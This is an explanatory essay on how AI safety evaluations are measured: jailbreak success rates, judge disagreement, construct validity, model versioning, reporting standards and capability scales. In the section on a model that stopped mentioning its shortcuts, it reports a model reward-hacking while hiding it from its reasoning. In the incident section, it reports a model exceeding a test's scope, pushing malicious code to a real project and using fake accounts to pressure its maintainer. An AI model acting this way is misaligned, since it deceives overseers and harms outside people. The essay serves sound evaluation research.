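"Attack success rate" has several meanings. An attack, often called a jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some benchmarks count every success, some count each successful strategy only once, and others grade how harmful the answers are. Papers also differ in how many attempts they allow an attacker.

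Suppose a harmful request has an independent 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt. A paper that counts single attempts reports 2 per cent, while one that counts any success in fifty attempts reports

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.364 ≈ 64 per cent

A reader who knows the number of attempts can convert one figure into the other here, but only because there is a single request. A benchmark has many requests, and some are easier than others. An average of 2 per cent over 100 requests could come from any of these patterns:

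| Chance of success per attempt | Single attempts | Any success in fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 64% |
| 10% for 20 requests, 0% for the other 80 | 2% | 20% |
| 100% for 2 requests, 0% for the other 98 | 2% | 2% |

To convert between the two rates, a reader needs the number of attempts and successes for each request. The reader also needs to know whether the testers stopped at the first success and whether the attempts were independent, since many attacks use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Testing each request only once cannot provide these figures, because a single attempt cannot distinguish a 2 per cent chance of success from no chance.

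*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), shows that a published comparison of two attacks gave them unequal numbers of attempts. The original study reported that Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and an older attack, GCG, on 31 per cent. Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used the most promising one, while GCG got one answer. With 392 independent attempts, even a request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time.

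They also tested Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, without any attack. They sent it each of 160 requests fifty times, with the temperature setting raised to make its answers more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 attacks on the same model, also with about fifty attempts. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the attack's apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

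In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature and related settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts began to rise at much lower temperatures. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded. These changes cancelled out in the average but not over repeated attempts, so the average was a poor guide to what a persistent user could get.

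### Changing the judge

A reader with a full record of attempts can recalculate a success rate for one attempt or fifty, but if the judge changes, someone has to reread the answers.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used three judges to score eight attacks on three small models, with 50 harmful requests for each. The simplest judge was a program that searched for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The last was an AI model, Qwen3-30B, which followed written instructions to check whether an answer refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. Three of the attacks, and a separate test in which they sent Llama 2 each request 100 times with no attack, gave these success rates:

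| Test | Phrase search | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Same request 100 times | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks when measured by the phrase search and the worst when measured by Qwen3. Much of the gap came from answers that only translated the request back into English, as 31 of the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, did. The phrase search counted these answers as successes because they contained no refusal, although they were of no use to an attacker.

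No fixed correction would make the judges' scores agree, because the classifier gave far higher scores than Qwen3 for translation and far lower scores for science fiction. The judges may also have scored different answers in some cases. When an attack produced several answers, a separate program chose one for the classifier, while Qwen3 scored all of them and kept the highest score. Nguyen and colleagues say that all the judges used the same set of answers, but the thesis behind the paper does not fully specify which ones each judge received. The selection of answers may explain some of the gap, but it can hardly explain a fall from 96 to 2.7 per cent.

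In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) avoided this uncertainty by giving three judges the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers want to know whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. Young gave twelve models exam questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and kept the cases in which a model switched to that answer. The judges then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

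A program with 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.6 per cent when a panel of three AI models reviewed the cases where the program had found none. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was actually a reason for the answer, put it at 69.7 per cent. The panel method and Claude differed most on hints that appealed to someone's opinion, such as a professor's, with results of 97.3 and 53.9 per cent respectively.

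The panel method's scores were on average 12.9 points higher than Claude's, but subtracting 12.9 from them would not convert them to Claude's scores. The subtraction would give Qwen3.5-27B 86.0 per cent, compared with Claude's 68.3, and OLMo-3.1-32B 59.0 per cent, compared with Claude's 81.0. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel method and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth with the panel method and third with Claude.

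Two methods can also give similar totals while disagreeing on many individual cases. For hints about how a program would grade the answer, the panel method gave 80.6 per cent and Claude gave 77.7 per cent. They disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 cases, or nearly one in five, and the totals were close only because most of these disagreements cancelled out.

When two judges are trying to apply the same rule, the difference between them is one of standard, and researchers can estimate it. Let *t* be the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that a judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average the judge will report

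*ht* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Suppose two models each have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent. For the first model, the judge recognises 76 per cent of successes (*h*) and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures as successes (*f*), so the measured rate is 46 per cent. For the second, the figures are 90 and 30 per cent, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both models, but the second looks much less safe. The equation gives the true rate if *h* and *f* are known, but estimating them requires answers that trusted people have already labelled. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should measure *h* and *f* separately for each model and type of attack, which studies rarely do.

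Judges that apply different rules measure different quantities, and the equation does not help. The phrase search measures how often a model fails to refuse, while Qwen3 is instructed to measure how often it gives specific and convincing help. Young's text patterns detect mentions of the hint, while Claude checks for evidence that the answer depended on it, so detecting mentions more accurately would still not measure dependence. Young does not claim that any of the three judges is correct.

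### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

One metric can show a model improving while another shows it getting worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. Google's researchers revisited a small training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. They looked at how often the model took shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended, and how often it mentioned them.

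Google measured open discussion of shortcuts by the frequency of related terms in the model's reasoning, and this fell by 61 per cent during the run. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer who tracked only the discussion of shortcuts would have concluded that the model was taking fewer of them.

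If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model did not admit to would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it admitted to would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10 per cent. The drop in the terms was far larger, so even counting words and counting admissions would have given quite different impressions.

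Both metrics were reasonable and could both have been accurate, since one measured what the model wrote about shortcuts and the other measured whether it took them. The two may well have moved together until pressure on the model's reasoning reduced how often it mentioned shortcuts. In a similar run without this pressure, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the fall. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to larger runs.

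### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is a trait that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the trait it is named after. Safety and honesty are constructs too, so the question of construct validity also applies to AI benchmarks.

The simplest check is to read the test items. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for the 160 supposedly harmful requests that they had put to Llama 2. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions on adult websites work. Of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The study that introduced the set had reported attack success rates of more than 80 per cent in this category for two OpenAI models and treated them as evidence of a serious weakness,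 even though answering some of the requests was the right thing to do.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions because they test for traits, such as "harmlessness", that people define in different ways. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

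Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Leaving these out matters most for small benchmarks. If an attack succeeds on 32 of 50 requests, its success rate is 64 per cent, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Another attack that scores 54 per cent on a different sample of 50 may be just as effective.

The review also relied on expert judgement, so its percentages are approximate. When two experts read the same article, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. A European Commission review, summarised in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), supports the first review's general conclusion. It found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor construct validity, misaligned incentives and the risk that developers will game the tests.

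Researchers can also compare a benchmark's results with those of other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two patterns to look for. Tests of the same trait should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other traits (discriminant validity).

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the trait each was supposed to measure and compared the resulting model rankings. Safety benchmarks for the same trait often ranked the models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same trait.

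BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, is a clear example of a benchmark with a misleading name. Its accuracy score ranked the models tested more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. This is plausible because BBQ asks questions about short passages, and a model may answer wrongly because it misreads the passage as well as because it is biased. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark when they release a model, but a higher score may show only that the new model reasons better.

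### The case for many metrics

Safety benchmarks can be sound even if they agree only weakly with each other. Desai and colleagues suggest that traits such as bias may have several dimensions, in which case two sound benchmarks could measure different ones. For example, a model might avoid insulting a group of people but still give them worse advice about loans. Averaging the two results would hide the worse loan advice, which is the problem a bank most needs to know about.

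Different risks also require different metrics. A company worried about ordinary users stumbling on a harmful answer can use the single-attempt rate, but it needs the rate over many attempts if the danger is a determined attacker with a script. A hospital may care more about wrongly refused questions than a toy manufacturer does. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the parts of a complex trait separately, and Nguyen and colleagues would split the attack success rate into separate reports on whether the model complied, how harmful the answer was, what resources the attack required and how much the result depended on the settings.

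This is a good defence of having many metrics, but not of giving them the same name or of using judges that disagree about whether the same answer meets the same rule. The defence is also hard to test, because two benchmarks that measure different aspects of bias can correlate as weakly as two that measure bias badly. To tell these cases apart, researchers need an account of what the aspects are and how they should be related. Telegraph engineers measured current, resistance and electromotive force separately without confusion because they could use Ohm's law to calculate how a change in one would affect the others. Researchers have no comparable law for predicting how many more harmless questions a model will refuse when its developer trains it to refuse more harmful ones.

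## Model versions and reporting conventions

Two laboratories can use the same requests, metric and judge and still get different scores for an AI model, because the model's name does not guarantee that they tested the same system. Developers change the weights, the accompanying instructions and the filters that check the answers under the same name, and they eventually withdraw the model. The name is therefore a poor reference, closer to the telegraph companies' "mile of copper wire" than to a British Association resistance coil, which a buyer could keep and measure again.

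### What can change behind a name

In the best-known study of the problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about what guessing would give. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, but largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, so the drop was a poor measure of the programs' quality. The researchers could make the comparison only because OpenAI still offered both versions under separate labels.

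Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained that its usual tests had looked good, but that none of the tests it relied on before release measured flattery. Results recorded for "GPT-4o" that weekend therefore came from a version that existed for only a few days.

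Evaluators often test a model before its developer has finished it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. One was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The results for the snapshot apply to the released model only if Anthropic changed nothing relevant before release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two checkpoints (saved states of the weights) of Claude Mythos Preview, about a month apart. ARY News reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer one completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It is hard to be sure how much the checkpoint mattered. If the older one had also made ten attempts and failed them all, all three successes would fall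 in the newer one's ten by luck about one time in ten.

A company can also sell one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and risks. Fable has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity work, including some harmless work. Only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. A test of how often each product refuses harmless questions about computer security would partly measure the safeguards.

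The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's words, makes a similar difference. In an earlier card, Anthropic described some problems with Mythos 5's behaviour that it had largely dealt with by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer website. A researcher who uses the model through the developer interface supplies a different prompt, or none, and may still see those problems.

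Faults in the computers that run a model can also change its answers. In August and September 2025, three such faults made some of Anthropic's models give worse answers, while the models' weights and names stayed the same. One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server, affecting 16 per cent of those requests in the worst hour.

The amount of computing a tester allows affects results most on long tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview's results on AISI's simulated attacks were still improving at 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

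Even with everything fixed, a model can give different outputs for identical inputs. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab used this setting to ask an open model from the Qwen family 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in Queens, New York, and 8 in New York City.

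The cause is rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it cannot store so many digits, but if it does the subtraction first it gets 0.1. Servers handle requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order in which they add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the texts differ from then on. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order never changed, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This kind of variation usually has little effect on an average over hundreds of questions, but it may make a single alarming transcript impossible to reproduce.

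### Snapshots, preserved weights and open models

The easiest remedy is to name a dated snapshot, which takes only a few extra characters. OpenAI's label "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to one fixed version, while the plain "gpt-4o" can switch to a newer one, as can some Google labels that end in "latest" and are meant to change. Naming the snapshot would not have protected anyone from the server faults of 2025, however, and it works only until the developer switches the snapshot off.

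Developers retire old models because keeping them running ties up expensive chips. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and gave the loss to research as one reason. Outside researchers cannot test weights that are only held in Anthropic's storage. Anthropic kept one model, Claude Opus 3, open to paying subscribers after retiring it in January 2026. OpenAI and Google publish retirement schedules, which list when access will end but include no promise to preserve the weights. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to software developers for the time being.

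Open-weight models are much better reference objects because their developers publish the weights. Any laboratory can download a copy, keep it indefinitely and compare a short digital fingerprint to confirm that it is identical to everyone else's, whereas no two resistance coils were ever identical.

Laboratories that use copies of the same model still have to run them the same way for their results to be comparable. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave competition mathematics problems to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, through several companies that host the same weights. The best hosts scored 93.3 per cent, while Microsoft's scored 80.0 per cent. Microsoft's engineers traced the gap to old software that ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model does. A user who chose the highest setting would have had no way of knowing that it was ignored.

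Two groups with rival tests could run them on the same open model, with the same software, before testing closed models. If the results differ, the difference comes from the tests, and the groups can compare transcripts to look for the cause. This calibrates the tests on only one model, though, and a judge's error rates can change from model to model.

Open models also cannot substitute for the strongest closed ones, which are some months ahead. This gap matters because some bad behaviour requires skill. A model that cannot register a fake account will never use one to deceive anybody, so a score of zero would show only that it was incapable. Outsiders also cannot learn from an open model how a closed one's safeguards work or how its developer trained it. Researchers have to rely on what people with access write down when the weights are secret.

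### One incident, measured by two organisations

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the same misconduct by the same model, which gives an unusual chance to compare their figures. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI had tasked AI models with retrieving protected data from simulated computer networks. In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation's scope, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

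The sources agree on the model version and the main settings. AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect the generally available Fable 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also states that these safeguards were absent. The results therefore do not give a rate for the product most people use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the instructions for some of the challenges mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution.

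The basic counts also agree, but readers can easily confuse them. Willison (2026), quoting AISI's technical report, gives 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. Only 10 attempts produced those actions, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the margin of error extends from about 11 to 35 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two actions in what must have been a single run out of 35. The "19 in 122" figure therefore counts individual actions across models, while "9 in 43" counts Mythos 5 runs with at least one such action. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both organisations were reading the same transcripts.

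The rates diverge once the researchers run new tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two that the researchers carried out for AISI. For the replay, they took the summary of earlier work that the model had been continuing from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. For the second test, they wrote 100 new scenarios in which a model had a permitted target but could attack outsiders instead.

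eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* gives approximate rates from simulations that Anthropic itself ran for an assessment of other incidents. This was apparently its assessment of four cases in which Claude was told it had no internet access but was connected by mistake.

| Test | What counts | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's original test, 43 runs | Any unsanctioned action | 21% | not tested |
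| AISI's replay with 16 clarifications, 25 runs | Carrying out, attempting or preparing an attack on the maintainer | 100% | varied |
| The same, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", 25 runs | As above | 12% | not reported |
| AISI's 100 new scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's simulations of other incidents | Severely harmful actions | about 80% | about 30% |

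The last two figures for Mythos 5.1, 30 and 0.3 per cent, come from tests that used different scenarios, counted different actions and had the model take over at different points, so the hundredfold gap does not imply that either organisation made an error. AISI's own two tests also gave different results for this model. Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack in the replay, where an earlier run had already prepared it, but almost never got as far as delivering one in the new scenarios. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, with a delivery rate of zero in the new scenarios.

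Ratios do not carry over between the two sets of tests either, although they would between two private units of length. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the rate falls by a factor of 200 in AISI's scenarios but by a factor of less than 3 in Anthropic's simulations. The order of the models does carry over. According to XenoSpectrum, both organisations found in their October reports that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models were much less so. This ranking is useful, but a company cannot use it to estimate how often to expect trouble.

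### What a reader needs in order to reuse a number

AISI's report is more detailed than most and shows how much a percentage alone leaves out. Readers first need to know the exact model version and settings. Järviniemi and colleagues ran every model at its maximum reasoning setting except GPT-5.5, which ran at "xhigh", and turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work.

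The prompts matter just as much. The original summary in the July run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, and the researchers replaced these with neutral, accurate words for the replay. The original wording gives a model a better excuse to attack, so another group that resumed the run from it might well get a higher attack rate from some models.

Whether a difference between models is worth explaining depends on sample size and uncertainty. In the new scenarios, Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of 300 runs (0.3 per cent) and Opus 5.5 in none of 300 (0 per cent). A model that attacked in 1 per cent of runs would still have no attacks in 300 runs about one time in twenty, so these results barely distinguish Opus 5.5 from Opus 5, which had a rate of 1 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the 300 runs are three repetitions of 100 scenarios.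 If a model attacks in only a few kinds of scenario, repeating the others adds little information.

Opus 5 judged all the results. It also steered the simulations and was one of the models under test. To correct the rates, a reader would need to know how often it misjudges transcripts like these. If it wrongly flagged one harmless run in 200, the effect on Mythos 5's result would be negligible. About 200 of that model's 500 runs did not end in an attempted delivery, so the error would add one false alarm to some 300 reported cases. But among Mythos 5.1's 300 runs, the same error rate would be expected to produce one or two false alarms, enough to account for the only case reported. The judge is also a model version, so when Anthropic retires Opus 5, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the classification exactly.

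Authors should also say what happened to runs that failed or stopped early. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it filled its one-million-token context, the most text it can handle at once, before reaching the turn limit. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that its rate of 8 per cent is therefore probably too low. Ranking it beside GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7 per cent, without that information would be misleading. Excluding the unfinished runs would not solve the problem, because the runs in which a model reasons longest may not be typical.

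When full transcripts are safe to share, they are better than any list of settings because another group can apply its own judge to them. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organisation read the unredacted records, and AISI is sharing them with METR, an independent evaluation group. The public versions must omit details that would identify the people attacked.

### Proposed standards and what developers publish

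Several groups have published written rules (*normes*, as distinct from measurement standards) for what a report should contain. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it identify the version they tested, describe how they tried to bring out its best performance, give the number of runs and the uncertainty, explain the grading, and compare the scores with those of people. Most of these items would also suit an alignment test with little change.

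NIST's draft guidance of January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers more subjects in less detail, from choosing and running a benchmark to analysing and reporting the results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, is developing Every Eval Ever, a common file format for results. A shared format lets a program collect thousands of scores together with their settings. It also makes missing information easy to spot, but it cannot supply a judge's error rate, for example, if nobody measured it.

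Developers' system cards explain why a company thinks a model is safe enough to release, so they mostly compare it with the company's own earlier models. Mythos 5's behaviour, for example, is "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. Such comparisons are a reasonable way to spot a change for the worse, provided the tests have stayed the same, but they don't show how either model compares with Google's or OpenAI's.

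A card's description of its methods can also be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that did not use that change. Anyone who had tried to reproduce the scores from the original card would have graded the answers differently. Such corrections are a reason to cite a card's date as well as its title.

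Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its model or system card, or without publishing one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* lists leading models against a set of common benchmarks in its chapter on responsible AI. Its widely repeated finding about these documents is that developers report capability benchmarks consistently, while most of the entries for safety and fairness are blank. Many companies use private tests or outside experts who try to make the model misbehave, so a blank does not mean that a company did no safety testing, but it does leave readers without a common test on which to compare the models. Filling in the blanks would help less than it might seem,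 because safety benchmarks for the same trait agree only weakly with one another, but it would at least let people see where the results conflict.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give regulators a detailed report on each of their most capable models, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They publish only summaries of the report and of their safety framework, with sensitive parts removed, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

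California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of those risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Revising a system prompt or retuning a safeguard can change a benchmark score, but presumably would not count as a substantial modification. Neither the code nor SB 53 names a benchmark that every developer must run, and a company can comply with SB 53 without publishing its judge's error rate.

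## Attempts to put AI systems on a common scale

Developers mostly choose their own benchmarks, so two AI models have often been tested on different ones. Examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers in different years. They deal with it using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Researchers now use it to rank AI models by capability, and some have begun to apply it to safety benchmarks.

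### Item response theory

In the usual version of the theory, the chance that a model passes a test item is

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the AI model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises as θ increases past *b*. If *a* is 1 for every item, this is the Rasch model, which some intelligence testers use. An AI model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of passing.

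Suppose that *a* = 1 and a model has θ = 1. It will pass 73 per cent of items with *b* = 0 and 27 per cent of items with *b* = 2. Someone who saw only the percentages might think they came from two different models. Turning the formula round gives

θ = *b* + (1/*a*) log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The easy test gives 0 + 1 = 1 and the hard test gives 2 − 1 = 1, so both tests give the same ability estimate.

This works only if someone already knows that the second test is harder by 2. Models that took both tests can show this. If one of them passes 50 per cent of the first test and 12 per cent of the second, the logarithms of its odds are 0 and about −2, so the difficulties differ by about 2, whatever the model's ability. This calibration would be wrong if the linking models had seen the answers to the first test during training. The second test would then look harder than it is, and the ability estimate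 for every model that took only the second would be too high.

The zero and the size of the unit are conventions. Adding 100 to every θ and every *b* changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying them all by 10 and dividing every *a* by 10. Researchers have to pick a convention, as chemists did between hydrogen = 1 and oxygen = 16.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, publishes the best-known scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which treats a whole benchmark as one item and the model's score on it as *p*. Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope (the *a* of the formula) in a single calculation, described in its *Methodology*. It fixes the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5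 at 150. It reports a 90 per cent interval for every model except these two, whose scores are set by definition, as the length of the old metal metre bar was.

Epoch itself calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". It means something only through the scores it predicts. The two benchmarks below have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
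|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point difference therefore corresponds to 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other. It has almost no effect on the scores of models far above or below a benchmark's difficulty, because they all score near 0 or 100 per cent. For that reason, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent.

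Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch recalculates the whole scale as new results come in, so even an old model's value can change, and values from the index should be cited with a date.

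Which model ranks first also depends on which benchmarks are included. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index that Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks alone, but on a software engineering index it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Epoch's researchers had earlier found a second pattern in benchmark scores besides general capability, which they nicknamed "Claudiness" after the models that showed it most.

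A larger disagreement appeared when Epoch graded real work by hand. Its staff collected tasks that they do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standard they expect of one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two reasons for this approach: benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

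In November, Epoch tested their successors. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models had roughly equal scores at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on the hand-graded work, and neither model met the employee standard.

Both results could be right because they measure different things. The index measures what a large set of benchmarks have in common, while the graders measured how well a model does the work of one small research group. Two models that tie on the index but differ in the graders' scores are not enough to show how to convert one measure into the other. The 17-point difference may not hold for another employer, since a law firm or a hospital would set different tasks.

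### METR's time horizon

The evaluation group METR measures the difficulty of a task in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon is not how long a model can work unattended. AI models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

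METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks against the clock. It then runs each model on each task several times and fits the curve

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the formula of item response theory with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. The steepness belongs to the model here, not to the item. Epoch has to infer difficulty from how other models did, whereas METR gets it from people. If β = 1 and *h* is two hours, the model should succeed on 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is only half an hour.

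The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. METR gave GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. A user who takes the horizon to mean that half of all attempts at a two-hour task will succeed may therefore find that the model fails a particular task every time.

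In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated some of the horizons again:

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the new tasks, the estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. Since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. METR thought the new tasks were better, but conceded that they brought a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". Both sets of estimates use hours, but they depend on which tasks are included, and METR had no fixed rule for choosing them.

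Another revision removed a penalty on steep curves that, as METR (2026) explained in March, had been included in the calculation by mistake. This cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with no new test results.

### The top of the range

By then METR had almost run out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 that took eight hours or more, people had completed only 5 under timed conditions, and METR had estimated how long the others would take. Its checks suggest that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three.

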